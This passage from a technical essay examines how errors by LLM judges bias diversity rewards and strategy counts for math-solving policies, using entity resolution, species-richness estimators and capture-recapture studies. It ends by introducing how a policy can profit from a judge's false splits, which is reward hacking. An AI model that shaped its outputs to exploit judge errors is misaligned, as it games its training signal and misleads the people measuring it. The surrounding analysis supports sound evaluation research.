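- The rise in s from 0.05 to 0.20, applied to the average share of same-strategy pairs, adds 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125.
- The fall in D from 0.30 to 0.20, multiplied by the average value of 1 − s − m, subtracts 0.10 × 0.775 = 0.0775.

An evaluator who saw only the total would conclude that variety had grown slightly.

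Differences in subject, as well as wording, could make the error rates unequal. A policy that learns to solve more geometry problems adds pairs from a subject in which human annotators often disagreed, and the judge may make more errors of both kinds on those pairs.

Two judges have ranked the same trained policies differently. GPT-5.2 found an average of 1.88 strategies among 16 solutions from a policy that DIVER had rewarded for using unusual equations, and 1.79 for a policy trained with plain GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 found 1.71 and 1.79, respectively. Error rates that vary between policies could explain the disagreement, but gaps of about 0.1 could also be noise. These figures are also cluster counts, which the pair formula doesn't describe. Barnes (2014) explains in *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* that an error on two singletons barely affects pairwise measures,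 though it can change the number of clusters.

### What this does to DARLING's reward

DARLING scores each rollout by the share of other rollouts that the judge labels different from it. The formula therefore applies to a single rollout as well as to the whole group, with D replaced by the rollout's true diversity score:

expected Div = s + (1 − s − m) × true Div

The error rates that matter are those of the verdicts used to compute the score. Li and colleagues describe grouping responses into clusters when the classifier finds them equivalent. When pairwise verdicts are inconsistent, clustering overrides some of them, so the error rates in the reward may differ from the classifier's error rates on isolated pairs.

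Li and colleagues sample eight rollouts per problem. Suppose all eight are correct, six use one strategy and two use another, and DARLING doesn't rescale the scores. The true Div is 2/7 for each of the six and 6/7 for each of the two. If s and m are both 0.1 for every rollout, the expected scores are about 0.33 for the six and 0.79 for the two. DARLING subtracts the group's mean, which removes the floor from the advantages but not the shrinkage, so the expected advantage of the rarer strategy falls from 0.43 to 0.34.

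Subtracting the mean doesn't help when errors affect some rollouts more than others. In the quadratic example where the errors cancel, the average Div is correct at 0.8. But solution 1, an ordinary use of the formula, has a Div of 1 and an advantage of +0.2, while solution 5, the only one that completes the square, has a Div of 3/4 and an advantage of −0.05. With a perfect judge, solution 5 would have the advantage of +0.2 and solution 1 would have −0.05.

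The effect can be larger when all the rollouts share a strategy. Suppose eight correct rollouts do. With a perfect judge, each gets an advantage of zero. If the judge separates one from the other seven because of its unusual notation, that rollout has a Div of 1 and the others each have a Div of 1/7. Its advantage becomes +0.75, and each of the others gets about −0.11.

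## How do wrong verdicts on pairs change the number of clusters?

The pair share averages many verdicts, so one wrong verdict barely changes it. A single error can affect a cluster count more, depending on the rule that turns the judge's verdicts into a partition. That rule determines whether the error has no effect, adds one cluster or merges two large ones. Two systems with the same s and m can therefore report different numbers of strategies for the same solutions.

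Database researchers met this problem decades earlier in entity resolution, the task of deciding which records refer to the same person, business or publication. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, review methods that compare records two at a time and then add a clustering step, because the separate comparisons can contradict each other. Solutions take the place of records here, and strategies take the place of entities. Four clustering rules matter for strategy judges:

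- Transitive closure: the judge compares every pair, and any solutions connected by a chain of "same" verdicts go into one cluster.
- First-member comparison: solutions arrive one at a time, and the judge compares each with the first member of each existing cluster. The solution joins the first cluster that gets a "same" verdict, or starts a new one if none does.
- Sequential inference: the judge answers questions about pairs in some order, and the system skips any question whose answer follows from earlier answers.
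- Whole-group judging: the judge sees all the solutions in one prompt and returns a partition directly.

Suppose the judge finds solutions 1 and 2 the same, 2 and 3 the same, but 1 and 3 different. Transitive closure gives one cluster. First-member comparison, taking the solutions in numerical order, gives two because it compares solution 3 only with solution 1. Sequential inference gives one cluster if the pair 1 and 3 comes last, because the system then infers that they are the same without using the judge. If that pair comes earlier, the result is two clusters.

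### Eight solutions under two rules

The illustrative arithmetic below assumes that the judge errs independently on each pair, with the same s and m throughout, and compares the two rules that are easiest to calculate.

The first case is eight solutions that all share one strategy, with s = 0.1. Under transitive closure, a solution ends up alone only if the judge wrongly separates it from all seven others, which has a probability of 0.1⁷. The chance that this happens to any of the eight is about 8 × 0.1⁷, or less than one in a million. Larger groups are even less likely to be separated from the rest, so transitive closure almost always produces one cluster. It would still do so 94% of the time if the judge separated half of all same-strategy pairs.

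First-member comparison is much more sensitive to judge errors here. The judge compares each of the other seven solutions with the first one, and all seven verdicts are correct with a probability of 0.9⁷, or 47.8%. Once a second cluster exists, a later solution starts a third only if the judge wrongly separates it from the first member of both clusters, which has a probability of 0.1², or 1%. The outcome is one cluster 47.8% of the time, two 50.4% of the time and three or more 1.8% of the time. The average is 0.478 + 2 × 0.504 + 3 × 0.018 ≈ 1.54.

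Now suppose that all eight solutions use different strategies and m = 0.1. The 28 pairs produce 2.8 false "same" verdicts on average. Under transitive closure, each false verdict lowers the count by one, unless a chain of other "same" verdicts already connects the two solutions. On average, only about 0.08 verdicts are redundant in this way, so the expected count is 8 − 2.8 + 0.08 ≈ 5.3.

With first-member comparison, a solution compared with k existing clusters starts a new one with probability 0.9ᵏ. Averaged over the possible values of k, the probabilities for the eight solutions are 1, 0.90, 0.82, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.57, which add up to an expected count of about 6.0 clusters. The loss is smaller than with transitive closure because a solution that the judge matches to two clusters joins only one of them instead of fusing them. Solutions that have already joined a cluster also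 cause no further merges, since the judge compares newcomers only with first members.

A mixed group exposes both weaknesses. Suppose six solutions use one strategy and two use another, with s and m both at 0.1:

| Eight solutions | Error rates | True count | Transitive closure | First-member comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | s = 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| All different | m = 0.1 | 8 | 5.28 | 5.98 |
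| Six and two | s = m = 0.1 | 2 | 1.36 | 2.46 |

In the last row, a wrong verdict on any of the 12 pairs with different strategies can make transitive closure wrongly merge clusters, and the judge gets all 12 right only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Transitive closure reports a single cluster in about two thirds of such groups and understates the count by about a third. First-member comparison, averaged over all orders of arrival, overstates the count by almost a quarter because false splits add clusters. The raw verdicts give an expected pair share of 0.44, against a true share of 0.43, so an evaluator who checked only the pair share would see almost no bias.

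Under the 1/n reward, a group's total reward equals its cluster count, so this group would receive an average total of 1.36 with one rule and 2.46 with the other, even though the policy's solutions and the judge's error rates would be the same.

### How one false "same" verdict joins two large clusters

Transitive closure becomes riskier as clusters grow. Suppose 32 solutions use one strategy and 32 use another, and the judge makes no false splits but has a false merge rate of only 1%. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs with different strategies. The chance that the judge gets all of them right is

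0.99¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.000034

or about one in 29,000. In every other case at least one false "same" verdict links the two groups, and transitive closure reports one strategy instead of two. On average there are about ten such verdicts, any one of which would be enough.

The raw pair share barely changes. Its true value is 0.508 (1,024 of 2,016 pairs), and its expected observed value is 0.503. But if the evaluator calculates the pair share from the finished clusters, it falls to zero, because every solution is now in the same cluster.

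First-member comparison would almost certainly report two clusters here. It makes only 94 comparisons, 32 of them between different strategies, so it makes about 0.3 false merges on average. Each false merge puts only one solution into the wrong cluster, and the judge would have to misplace all 32 solutions that use the second strategy to lose that cluster. A false merge does lower the count when the misplaced solution is the only one that uses its strategy, which is why rare strategies need separate treatment.

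Another option is correlation clustering, which looks for the partition that agrees with as many pair verdicts as possible (Binette and Steorts). In this example, keeping the two groups apart contradicts about 10 verdicts and joining them contradicts about 1,014, so the method would keep them apart. Finding the best partition becomes very hard for large collections, so practical systems use approximations.

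### What happened in databases

Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, tested clustering rules on six real databases of 864 to five million records. Their baseline avoids chains by assigning each record to the cluster of its best match. They scored the results by pair F1, which combines precision (the share of pairs placed together that belong together) and recall (the share of pairs belonging together that the system placed together). A perfect score is 1.

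| Collection | Baseline F1 | F1 with transitive closure |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 0.321 | 0.885 |
| Geographic settlements | 0.889 | 0.771 |
| DBLP-Scholar (publications) | 0.424 | 0.371 |
| MusicBrainz (music) | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| NCV (five million records) | 0.667 | 0.002 |

On the two largest collections, transitive closure linked unrelated records through common field values, forming giant clusters. Precision on NCV fell from 0.500 to 0.001, so about 999 of every 1,000 pairs placed together did not belong together. On Cora, however, transitive closure repaired many true clusters that the baseline had split.

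Pavani and colleagues give an example with restaurant listings. One listing for Sakura Sushi has an address in Portland, another has an address in Seattle, and a third has only the name. The third listing conflicts with neither of the others, so a matcher may link it to both, and transitive closure then merges the two restaurants without comparing them directly. A very brief solution could cause two strategies to be merged in the same way. If a solution to the quadratic just states the roots 2 and 3 and checks them, a judge might call it the same as a solution by formula and also the same as one by factoring.

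Pavani and colleagues suggest that transitive closure is safe when the baseline's precision is above 0.9 and dangerous when it is below 0.5. Their results don't fully support the 0.9 threshold, since transitive closure lowered F1 on the settlements even though the baseline's precision there was 0.994. They also tested a compromise that compares up to three representatives from each of two clusters and joins the clusters only if no verdict is negative. This raised F1 on the settlements to 0.972 and kept it at 0.667 on NCV. On MusicBrainz it reached only 0.277, well below the baseline, because the underlying matches were too unreliable. They ran each experiment with one random seed, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

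In a second comparison, *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven clustering methods on three simulated collections and on South African HIV laboratory records. A less obvious drawback of several of the best methods is that they judge each link by the links around it, so they may cut a lone link between two dense groups. On a collection of 50,000 simulated records, the best method reduced linkage error by 66% relative to transitive closure, with error measured against the best result any clustering method could have achieved.

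Most of that gain came from finding true matches that transitive closure had missed. Recall rose by 9.7 percentage points and precision by only 0.9. Lauren and colleagues had tuned each method's threshold for accepting links to get its best overall score. Transitive closure discards every link below its threshold, so a user who sets a strict threshold to avoid chains also loses weak links that are correct.

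That drawback should be smaller for a judge that compares every pair of solutions. Record-linkage systems compare only plausible matches because databases are too large to compare every pair, so only a few links may connect a true cluster. Eight solutions that share a strategy form 28 pairs, and as few as seven "same" verdicts can connect them all. But comparing every pair also gives the judge more chances to give a false "same" verdict, and one is enough to merge two strategies into a single cluster.

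### When the system infers answers instead of asking

Sequential inference saves queries, but it gives a wrong answer more influence because later conclusions depend on it. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) analyzes a system that records the current groups and marks pairs of groups as different. The system infers "same" for two solutions already in the same group and "different" for two solutions whose groups are marked as different. Otherwise it asks the judge, accepts the answer and never revisits it.

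Suppose A, B and C share a strategy. The judge correctly labels A and B the same, then wrongly labels B and C different. The system infers that A and C are different too, so one wrong verdict has produced two wrong pairs. The result is consistent, so a consistency check would not detect the error. With transitive closure, the judge would also have compared A and C, and a correct "same" verdict would have put C back with the others.

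When all the solutions share a strategy, a single wrong answer can split them into at most two clusters, and the order of the questions determines the clusters' sizes. With eight solutions, separating one from the other seven makes 1 × 7 = 7 pairs wrong, while splitting them into two groups of four makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs wrong. The count is two either way, but the observed share of pairs in different clusters is 0.25 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. A reward of 1/n, where n is the size of a solution's cluster, gives the lone solution 1 and the others 1/7 each, whereas every solution in the even split receives 1/4.

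Gui and Shen prove that, when errors are independent and sufficiently rare, the safest order begins by comparing one solution, the pivot, with all the others. Eight solutions show why. Each of the seven comparisons with the pivot can cut off only one solution, at a cost of seven pairs, so the expected number of wrong pairs is about 7 × 7 × s = 49s. If the system instead compares 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, and so on along a chain, an error in the middle separates everything on its left from everything on its right. The expected number is then

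(7 + 12 + 15 + 16 + 15 + 12 + 7) × s = 84s

Asking about all 28 pairs and leaving the verdicts as they are would give 28s, though those verdicts might not form a partition.

The gap between orders is wide in larger groups. Gui and Shen simulated 100 records of one entity and made each answer wrong with a fixed probability:

| Wrong answers | Pairs wrongly separated, pivot first | Pairs wrongly separated, random order |
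|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 9.4% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 45.8% |
| 20% | 33.5% | 60.4% |

These percentages are shares of pairs, so they would be a poor guide to the bias in a count of clusters. Extending the first-member calculation above from eight solutions to 100, still with 10% errors, gives an average of about 2.6 clusters. Most of the solutions stay in the first cluster, about a tenth end up in a second, and a third cluster, if there is one, is usually tiny. So more than 80% of pairs can be right while the count is more than twice its true value.

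The damage from a false merge also depends on the order of comparisons. Gui and Shen show that with first-member comparison, a lone false merge puts one record into the wrong cluster and affects nothing else. In a random order, the system may accept the wrong link early, while both groups are still forming. The merged group then inherits the "different" verdicts of both groups, which can keep later records out of their proper cluster, so one false "same" verdict can also cause false splits. In simulations with two entities of 32 records each, a potential false merge did about 4.5 times as much damage to pairs in random order as with first-member comparison.

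All of these results assume that the errors fall on pairs at random, and Gui and Shen's own test with a language model shows that this assumption matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrongly answered 6.6% of questions about 62,423 pairs of citation records from the Cora collection, where the two records in each pair referred to the same publication. For every wrong answer, the final clusters contained 1.23 wrong pairs with the pivot order and 2.31 with a random order. Starting with the most similar texts gave 0.85, even though the theory suggests that this order can be among the worst.

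The similarity order did better because the model rarely erred on similar texts. On the pairs that mattered most in that order, 2.2% of its answers were wrong, compared with more than 8% for the other two orders. When Gui and Shen redistributed the same number of errors at random within each publication, the figure for the similarity order rose from 0.85 to 3.48, about as bad as random order. For strategy judges, starting with similar texts would help only if similar wording makes verdicts more reliable. It could backfire when two solutions share most of their setup but differ in one decisive step.

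### When the judge sees the whole group

Whole-group judging avoids contradictory verdicts, because any partition is consistent. Hu and colleagues use it to compute rewards, and Lee and colleagues use it for both rewards and evaluation. The judge's partition still implies a verdict on every pair, so s and m keep their meaning, but the errors are no longer independent.

The judge in Lee and colleagues' setup must name each group, describe its core idea in a sentence or two and list its members. Their prompt says that two solutions usually belong together if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both, so how general the judge makes that sentence affects every solution it might cover. In the angle-bisector problem discussed earlier, choosing one broad description over three narrower ones changes the verdict on 9 of the 15 pairs at once. If those verdicts were independent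 and each had a 10% chance of error, all nine would be wrong together in only one case in a billion.

As a result, s and m no longer determine the expected count, even for a known set of solutions. Consider again eight solutions with one strategy, and suppose that over many such groups the judge's partitions separate 10% of same-strategy pairs. Several patterns of error would produce that rate:

| What the judge does when it errs | Pairs separated | Share of groups affected | Average count |
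|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the eight into four and four | 16 of 28 | 17.5% | 1.18 |
| Removes one solution | 7 of 28 | 40% | 1.40 |
| Separates all eight | 28 of 28 | 10% | 1.70 |

With s fixed at 0.1, the average count could be anywhere from about 1.18 to 1.70, the values in the first and last rows. The range is wider for eight different strategies with m = 0.1. A judge that occasionally merges all eight would give an average count of 7.3, and one that only merges solutions in separate pairs would give 5.2. An error rate measured on isolated pairs cannot distinguish these patterns. It may not apply at all, since a judge that sees eight solutions at once can differ from one that sees two on what counts as the same strategy.

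Bundled errors are also harder to average away. Independent errors on many pairs of the same problem partly cancel in the pair share, but a judge's choice of granularity applies to the whole problem. Sampling more solutions to that problem gives a more precise estimate of the pair share under the judge's boundary, but doesn't correct the boundary.

### How two rounds of clustering can move whole groups

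When they evaluated a policy, Lee and colleagues clustered up to 64 correct solutions per problem in the two rounds described earlier. They first clustered the solutions in chunks of at most eight, then clustered one representative from each resulting group. The other solutions in each group joined the same final cluster as their representative.

Suppose the 64 solutions again divide evenly between two strategies, and each of the eight chunks happens to contain four of each. If the first round is correct, it produces 16 groups of four, so the final pass compares 16 representatives. A mistake there has three possible forms:

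- The judge puts one representative in a cluster of its own. Its four solutions leave the other 28 that share their strategy, which makes 4 × 28 = 112 pairs wrong and raises the count to three.
- The judge puts one representative with the wrong strategy. The count stays at two, but 112 pairs are wrongly separated and another 4 × 32 = 128 are wrongly joined.
- The judge decides that the two strategies are really one. All 1,024 pairs with different strategies become wrong at once, and the count falls to one.

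The final pass can repair false splits from the first round but not false merges. If the judge wrongly splits a strategy within a chunk, each part has its own representative in the final pass, where the judge can reunite them. If it wrongly merges two strategies within a chunk, only one representative reaches the final pass, which can't separate the solutions it represents. Together with a prompt that favors merging in doubtful cases, this should lower the count, although a false split in the final pass still raises it. Lee and colleagues don't report separate error rates for the two rounds.

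Clustering was a smaller task in training because Lee and colleagues sampled only eight rollouts per problem. All the correct ones fit into one chunk, so the judge never had to reconcile groups from different chunks. A judge could be accurate on the eight solutions that determine a reward and still miscount strategies among the 64 that determine an evaluation score, or the reverse.

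## Why do larger samples and rare strategies make the bias worse?

A small sample misses rare strategies, which makes the count too low. Collecting more solutions reduces this undercount, but it also gives the judge more solutions to mistakenly label as new strategies. These false splits make the count too high.

To compare the two biases, suppose that a policy uses three strategies, in 90%, 8% and 2% of its correct solutions. A sample of n solutions misses a strategy with share p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Eight solutions therefore miss the rarest strategy 85% of the time, and 64 solutions miss it 27% of the time. Suppose also that the judge wrongly isolates each solution with probability e = 0.03, putting it in a cluster of its own. A sample of n solutions then contains about e × n false singletons:

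| Solutions, n | True strategies in the sample | False singletons | Clusters reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 1.86 |
| 16 | 2.01 | 0.48 | 2.47 |
| 64 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 4.63 |
| 256 | 2.99 | 7.68 | 10.67 |

(The last column can fall slightly short of the sum of the two before it, because isolating a solution that is already alone adds no cluster.)

The biases cancel at about 25 solutions, where the judge's count averages three clusters. With 256 solutions, the sample contains nearly every strategy, but the judge's count is more than ten. The sample size at which the biases cancel depends on the policy's mix of strategies and on e, so an evaluator who doesn't know both can't choose it.

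A fairly accurate judge could have an e of 3%. If all the solutions share a strategy, the judge separates a pair whenever it isolates either solution, so s is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. GPT-5.2's two errors on undisputed human-labeled pairs are consistent with a rate that high. An e of 3% changes the pair share by about 0.06 at every sample size, but the count for this one-strategy policy rises from 1.24 with eight solutions to 2.92 with 64.

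This steady growth occurs only if each isolated solution stays alone after clustering. If errors fell independently on pairs, transitive closure would reconnect nearly all of these solutions. The e × n formula therefore better fits errors caused by something in the solution itself, such as odd notation that makes it look unlike all the others.

Rare strategies are hard to tell from these errors. In the example with 64 solutions, the sample contains on average about 0.4 strategies that really appear only once and 1.9 false singletons. About five of every six singletons are therefore errors, even though the judge wrongly isolates only 3% of solutions.

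False merges are also more likely to remove rare strategies from the count than common ones. Suppose the judge puts each solution into a wrong existing cluster with probability 10%, independently of the others. A strategy with one solution in the sample disappears from the count 10% of the time. A strategy with five solutions disappears only if the judge misplaces all five, which happens once in 100,000 samples.

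### What a false singleton adds to cov@N

Counts from samples of different sizes are not comparable, so Lee and colleagues use cov@N, the expected number of distinct strategies among N correct solutions. They draw 64 solutions to a problem, keep the M correct ones and cluster them. They then calculate how many of the clusters a random subset of N solutions would contain on average:

cov@N = Σ [1 − (M − nᵢ choose N) / (M choose N)], summed over clusters

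Here nᵢ is the size of cluster i, and "M choose N" is the number of ways to pick N solutions from M. The fraction is the probability that the subset misses the cluster. For a singleton, the term in brackets simplifies to N/M, the chance that the subset includes that solution. With N = 16, the value Lee and colleagues use, and M = 64, each false singleton split from a large cluster adds 0.25.

Two false singletons per problem therefore add 0.5 to cov@16. The reported cov@16 was 2.302 for the base model and 1.786 after GRPO training, a gap of 0.516. The judge could produce almost all of this gap just by creating two more false singletons per problem for the base model than for the trained one.

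This calculation shows how sensitive the measure is, but it does not show that the gap is an error. False singletons that are equally common for both models cancel in the comparison. A gap also appeared with Claude Sonnet 5, though it was about a third smaller. Three more GRPO training runs averaged 1.707 with a standard deviation of 0.091, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain the gap. However, repeating the training does not remove a bias that the judge introduces in every evaluation.

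Because M includes only correct solutions, one false singleton has more effect on a problem that the policy often gets wrong. It adds 0.5 if 32 of the 64 solutions are correct, and a full 1 if only 16 are. But a smaller M also gives the judge fewer solutions to isolate. If it isolates each with probability e, it creates about e × M false singletons, and each adds N/M:

expected addition ≈ (e × M) × (N/M) = e × N

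For e = 0.03 and N = 16, false singletons add about 0.48 to cov@16 for any M. Drawing more solutions therefore makes cov@16 less noisy but doesn't change this bias, and a larger N increases it. False singletons would account for the whole gap between the two models only if e were about 3.2 percentage points higher for the base model.

Other errors change cov@16 by different amounts. If the judge splits a cluster of 64 in half, cov@16 rises by almost 1, because a subset of 16 will nearly always contain solutions from both halves. Splitting a cluster of two raises it by only 0.06. A real strategy that appears once among the 64 solutions contributes 0.25, the same as a false singleton, so a false merge that absorbs it lowers cov@16 by 0.25.

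### Estimating strategies that never appeared

Some estimators also predict how many categories the sample missed. The best known come from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on wartime codebreaking. Their central result is that the probability that the next observation belongs to a new category is about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once in a sample of n observations.

Suppose we pick one of the n solutions at random and treat it as the newest. It adds a new strategy only if it is a singleton, meaning that no other solution in the sample uses its strategy. Since f₁ of the n solutions are singletons, this happens with probability f₁/n. The remaining probability, 1 − f₁/n, is the sample's coverage, which is the share of the policy's output that uses strategies already seen.

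McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, turn coverage into an estimated total by dividing the number of observed categories, K, by it:

Good–Turing estimate = K / (1 − f₁/n) = Kn / (n − f₁)

The division treats unseen categories as if they were about as common as observed ones. They are usually rarer, so when the labels are correct, the estimate tends to be too low.

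Chao1, an estimator from ecology, also uses f₂, the number of categories that appear exactly twice (doubletons). Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, give its formula, which for large samples is approximately:

Chao1 = K + f₁² / (2f₂)

If a sample has many singletons but few doubletons, its rare categories must be so rare that many others went unseen. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the expected number of unseen categories is at least about f₁²/(2f₂), so Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total number of categories. A bias-corrected version, K + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), also works when there are no doubletons.

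Both formulas rely on singletons for their evidence about what is missing, so they multiply the effect of false ones. Suppose that 64 solutions divide about evenly among three strategies. With a perfect judge there are no singletons, and both estimators give 3. If the judge isolates a few solutions, the results change as follows:

| False singletons | Clusters | cov@16 | Good–Turing | Bias-corrected Chao1 |
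|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 13 |

Larger samples make Chao1's bias worse because they contain more false singletons, and the estimate grows roughly with the square of their number. If e is 3% and all three strategies are common, the expected estimate is about 6.7 with 64 solutions and about 40 with 256. With a perfect judge, larger samples would contain fewer singletons, and the estimate would settle at 3.

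### Unseen meanings in model outputs

McCabe and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate to measure a model's uncertainty. They sample several answers to a question, typically ten, group those with the same meaning, and estimate how many different meanings the model could have produced. They calculate that ten answers will on average miss at least one meaning if there are more than four meanings and their frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on).

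The paper's preferred estimator takes the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and a count based on how similar the answers are. Across five models and four question sets, it was among the best methods for flagging incorrect answers.

But these methods take the classifier's groups as given. McCabe and colleagues did not test other ways of grouping, and they note that a classifier that separates answers over minor wording differences may inflate the final estimate. The methods' success at flagging incorrect answers doesn't rule this out, because an inflated count can still be higher when the model is unsure about a question.

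In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the undercount by grouping 100 answers per question by meaning and comparing the number of groups with estimates from smaller subsamples. The plain count was off by an average of 4.18 meanings with five answers and 1.54 with 50. Good–Turing reduced these errors to 3.66 and 1.43, and their own estimator, which also uses similarity between answers, reduced them to 2.86 and 1.14.

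Some of this improvement with sample size is automatic, because a subsample of all 100 answers would match the reference exactly. The reference also includes the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly assigns several of the 100 answers their own separate meanings, those count as real meanings that the small samples missed, and an estimator that extrapolates too far may appear more accurate.

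### Species created by sequencing errors

Ecologists have studied false singletons in more detail because many of them identify microbes from DNA sequences. A misread sequence can look like a new species and often appears only once.

Chiu and Chao simulated communities of 2,000 species and drew samples of 2,000 to 10,000 individuals. In one version of each simulation, every individual had a 10% chance of being mistaken for a new species. The number of singletons rose throughout when there were errors, but without them it eventually fell as the sample grew, because more species turned up a second time. They suggest tracking the number of singletons as data accumulate, since a count that never starts to fall may indicate errors.

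Their correction discards the observed number of singletons and predicts it from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times (f₂, f₃ and f₄):

estimated f₁ = 2f₂²/(3f₃) + 2f₂ × [f₂/(3f₃) − f₃/(4f₄)]

The first term applies Chao1's reasoning one step higher, using doubletons and tripletons to find a minimum for the number of singletons. The second term estimates how far that minimum falls short.

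Chiu and Chao applied the formula to viral DNA from pig feces. The 9,988 sequences contained 8,833 apparent types, of which 8,025 were singletons, 605 doubletons, 129 tripletons and 41 quadrupletons. The formula predicts only 2,831 singletons. Replacing the observed singleton count with the predicted one lowers the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 types to 10,261.

Nobody knows the true number, and other corrections give very different estimates. For the same sample, a method that models the ratios between successive frequency counts gave 846,113, while the software package CatchAll gave 1,990.

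The correction would rarely work on a single mathematics problem. In the example with three strategies and 64 solutions, there are no clusters of two, three or four, so the formula divides zero by zero. With one cluster of two, two clusters of three and one cluster of four, it gives −1/3 singletons. An insect study, *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* (2025), got negative values from sparse data and had to adapt the method. Pooling cluster sizes over many problems would give larger numbers, but the formula would still be reliable only if the small clusters were real. A judge that splits off two solutions together because both use the same unusual notation creates a false cluster of two, which the formula would count as a real one.

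Willis (2016), in *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons*, tested what happens when the singleton count is wrong in either direction. The simulated community had 5,000 species, and the table gives the typical error of each estimate, in species:

| Singleton count | Chao1 | Prediction without singletons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 83 |
| Doubled | 264 | 83 |
| Cut by 80% | 163 | 84 |

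The simulation's settings imply about 164 true singletons. Doubling that number adds 164 false species to the observed count and raises Chao1's estimate of unseen species by about 100. Ignoring the singletons avoids this problem but makes the estimate much less accurate when the singleton count is correct.

Willis does not generally recommend estimating total diversity without singletons, including by the method that produced the last column. Without a reliable singleton count, the uncertainty becomes so large that Willis considers the task essentially impossible.

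Deleting singletons can also remove real species. In a zooplankton study, *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates* (2015), keeping singletons produced extra clusters for some species that were already identified, but in a few cases it revealed species that the analysis would otherwise have missed. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* (2025), the standard program DADA2 removes singletons while Deblur, another standard program, keeps them, so estimates of the number of species depend partly on which program a researcher uses.

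Chiu and Chao recommend measures that give less weight to rare species. One of them, Simpson diversity, is 1/(1 − D), where D is the pair share. It is the number of equally common species that would produce the same D. In the example with 64 solutions and three strategies, four false singletons raise Simpson diversity only from about 3.1 to 3.5, but they raise Chao1 from 3 to 13. False singletons can still inflate Simpson diversity substantially. In the pig sample, where most sequences were singletons, the correction reduced it from 27,801 to 6,404.

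### Ghost animals

False splits also distort estimates of how many animals live in an area. In a capture-recapture study, researchers identify individual animals on several occasions and use the share of repeat sightings to estimate how many they never saw. If they fail to recognize an animal they have seen before, they add a "ghost" to the list and lose a repeat sighting. Both errors raise the population estimate.

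Johansson, Samelius and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, using 16 captive snow leopards whose identities they knew. Eight observers, four of them experienced at identifying snow leopards from such photographs, sorted 40 sets of photographs by individual. They wrongly separated a set from others of the same animal about 11% of the time and wrongly combined different animals about 4% of the time.

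Four of the leopards appeared in only one set, but seven of the eight observers reported between six and nine such animals, and the other reported three. The resulting population estimates were 35% too high on average. The experienced observers made fewer mistakes, but their estimates were still 33% too high.

In simulations based on a field study of 12 leopards, a 10% rate of false splits, in which observers mistake one animal for two, inflated the population estimate by about 25%. A single split inflated the estimate more when there were few sampling occasions and each animal was unlikely to be photographed. More occasions reduce the effect of each split, but they also produce more photographs for observers to split wrongly. Johansson and colleagues suggest checking every apparently new animal with special care, reporting how much observers disagree, and training observers on photographs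 of known animals, for which they created an online tool.

Researchers who identify animals from DNA in hair or droppings have the same problem. *Accurate recapture identification for genetic mark–recapture studies with error-tolerant likelihood-based match calling* (2016) describes how errors in reading the DNA make repeat sightings look like new animals and inflate population estimates, while testing too few genetic markers makes different animals look the same and can lower the estimates. Testing more markers helps distinguish animals but creates more opportunities for reading errors.

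Repeating the tests may not remove enough errors when the DNA is poor. In an otter study, *Non-Invasive Genetic Mark-Recapture as a Means to Study Population Sizes* (2015), between 44% and 51% of readings were wrong each year. The researchers repeated tests up to 26 times and removed the errors they found, but their checks suggested that some remained.

Another response is to allow for errors when matching samples. *Incorporating uncertainty into non-invasive DNA-based mark-recapture population estimates* proposes an algorithm that calculates the probability that two samples came from the same animal, instead of choosing a single set of matches. The algorithm then includes the uncertainty about matches in the variance of the population estimate. A similar calculation could work for strategy counts if the judge reported accurate probabilities that two solutions use the same strategy.

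### Misidentification can also hide species

Mistakes can raise or lower the count, depending on whether misidentified items are counted as new categories or assigned to existing ones. In the sequencing and snow leopard studies, many were counted as new categories. In plant surveys, people often mistake one species for another that is also present, so a species can be missing from the list without a false one replacing it.

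Yen and Chiu (2020), in *Richness Estimation with Species Identity Error*, measured species misidentification on an organic farm in Taiwan. They first had an investigator survey a small plot that contained 40 known weed species. The investigator recorded 35 of them, plus one species that was not there. From these results, they estimated that the investigator misidentified 14% of species and that 82% of those mistakes were to another species in the plot.

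Correcting a larger survey with these rates raised the estimated number of weed species from 92.4 to 105.4 and its standard error from 11.3 to 18.7. In the same study's simulations, surveying more of the area did not remove the undercount, because the investigator kept making the same kind of mistake.

Yen and Chiu learned from the known plot how often the investigator erred and how often the error led to a species already present, which they could not learn from the main survey. A set of solutions with known strategies could show the same things about a judge. But its mix of common and rare strategies would need to resemble the policy's, because the same error rate changes the count more when many strategies are rare.

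## How can a policy profit from false splits?

Training updates the policy on one group of rollouts at a time, so a single wrong verdict can change which solutions become more likely. A policy "profits" from a false split only in the sense that the judge's mistake raises the reward for a way of writing, which training then makes more common. The calculations below use invented numbers, and the experimental results are attributed to their sources.

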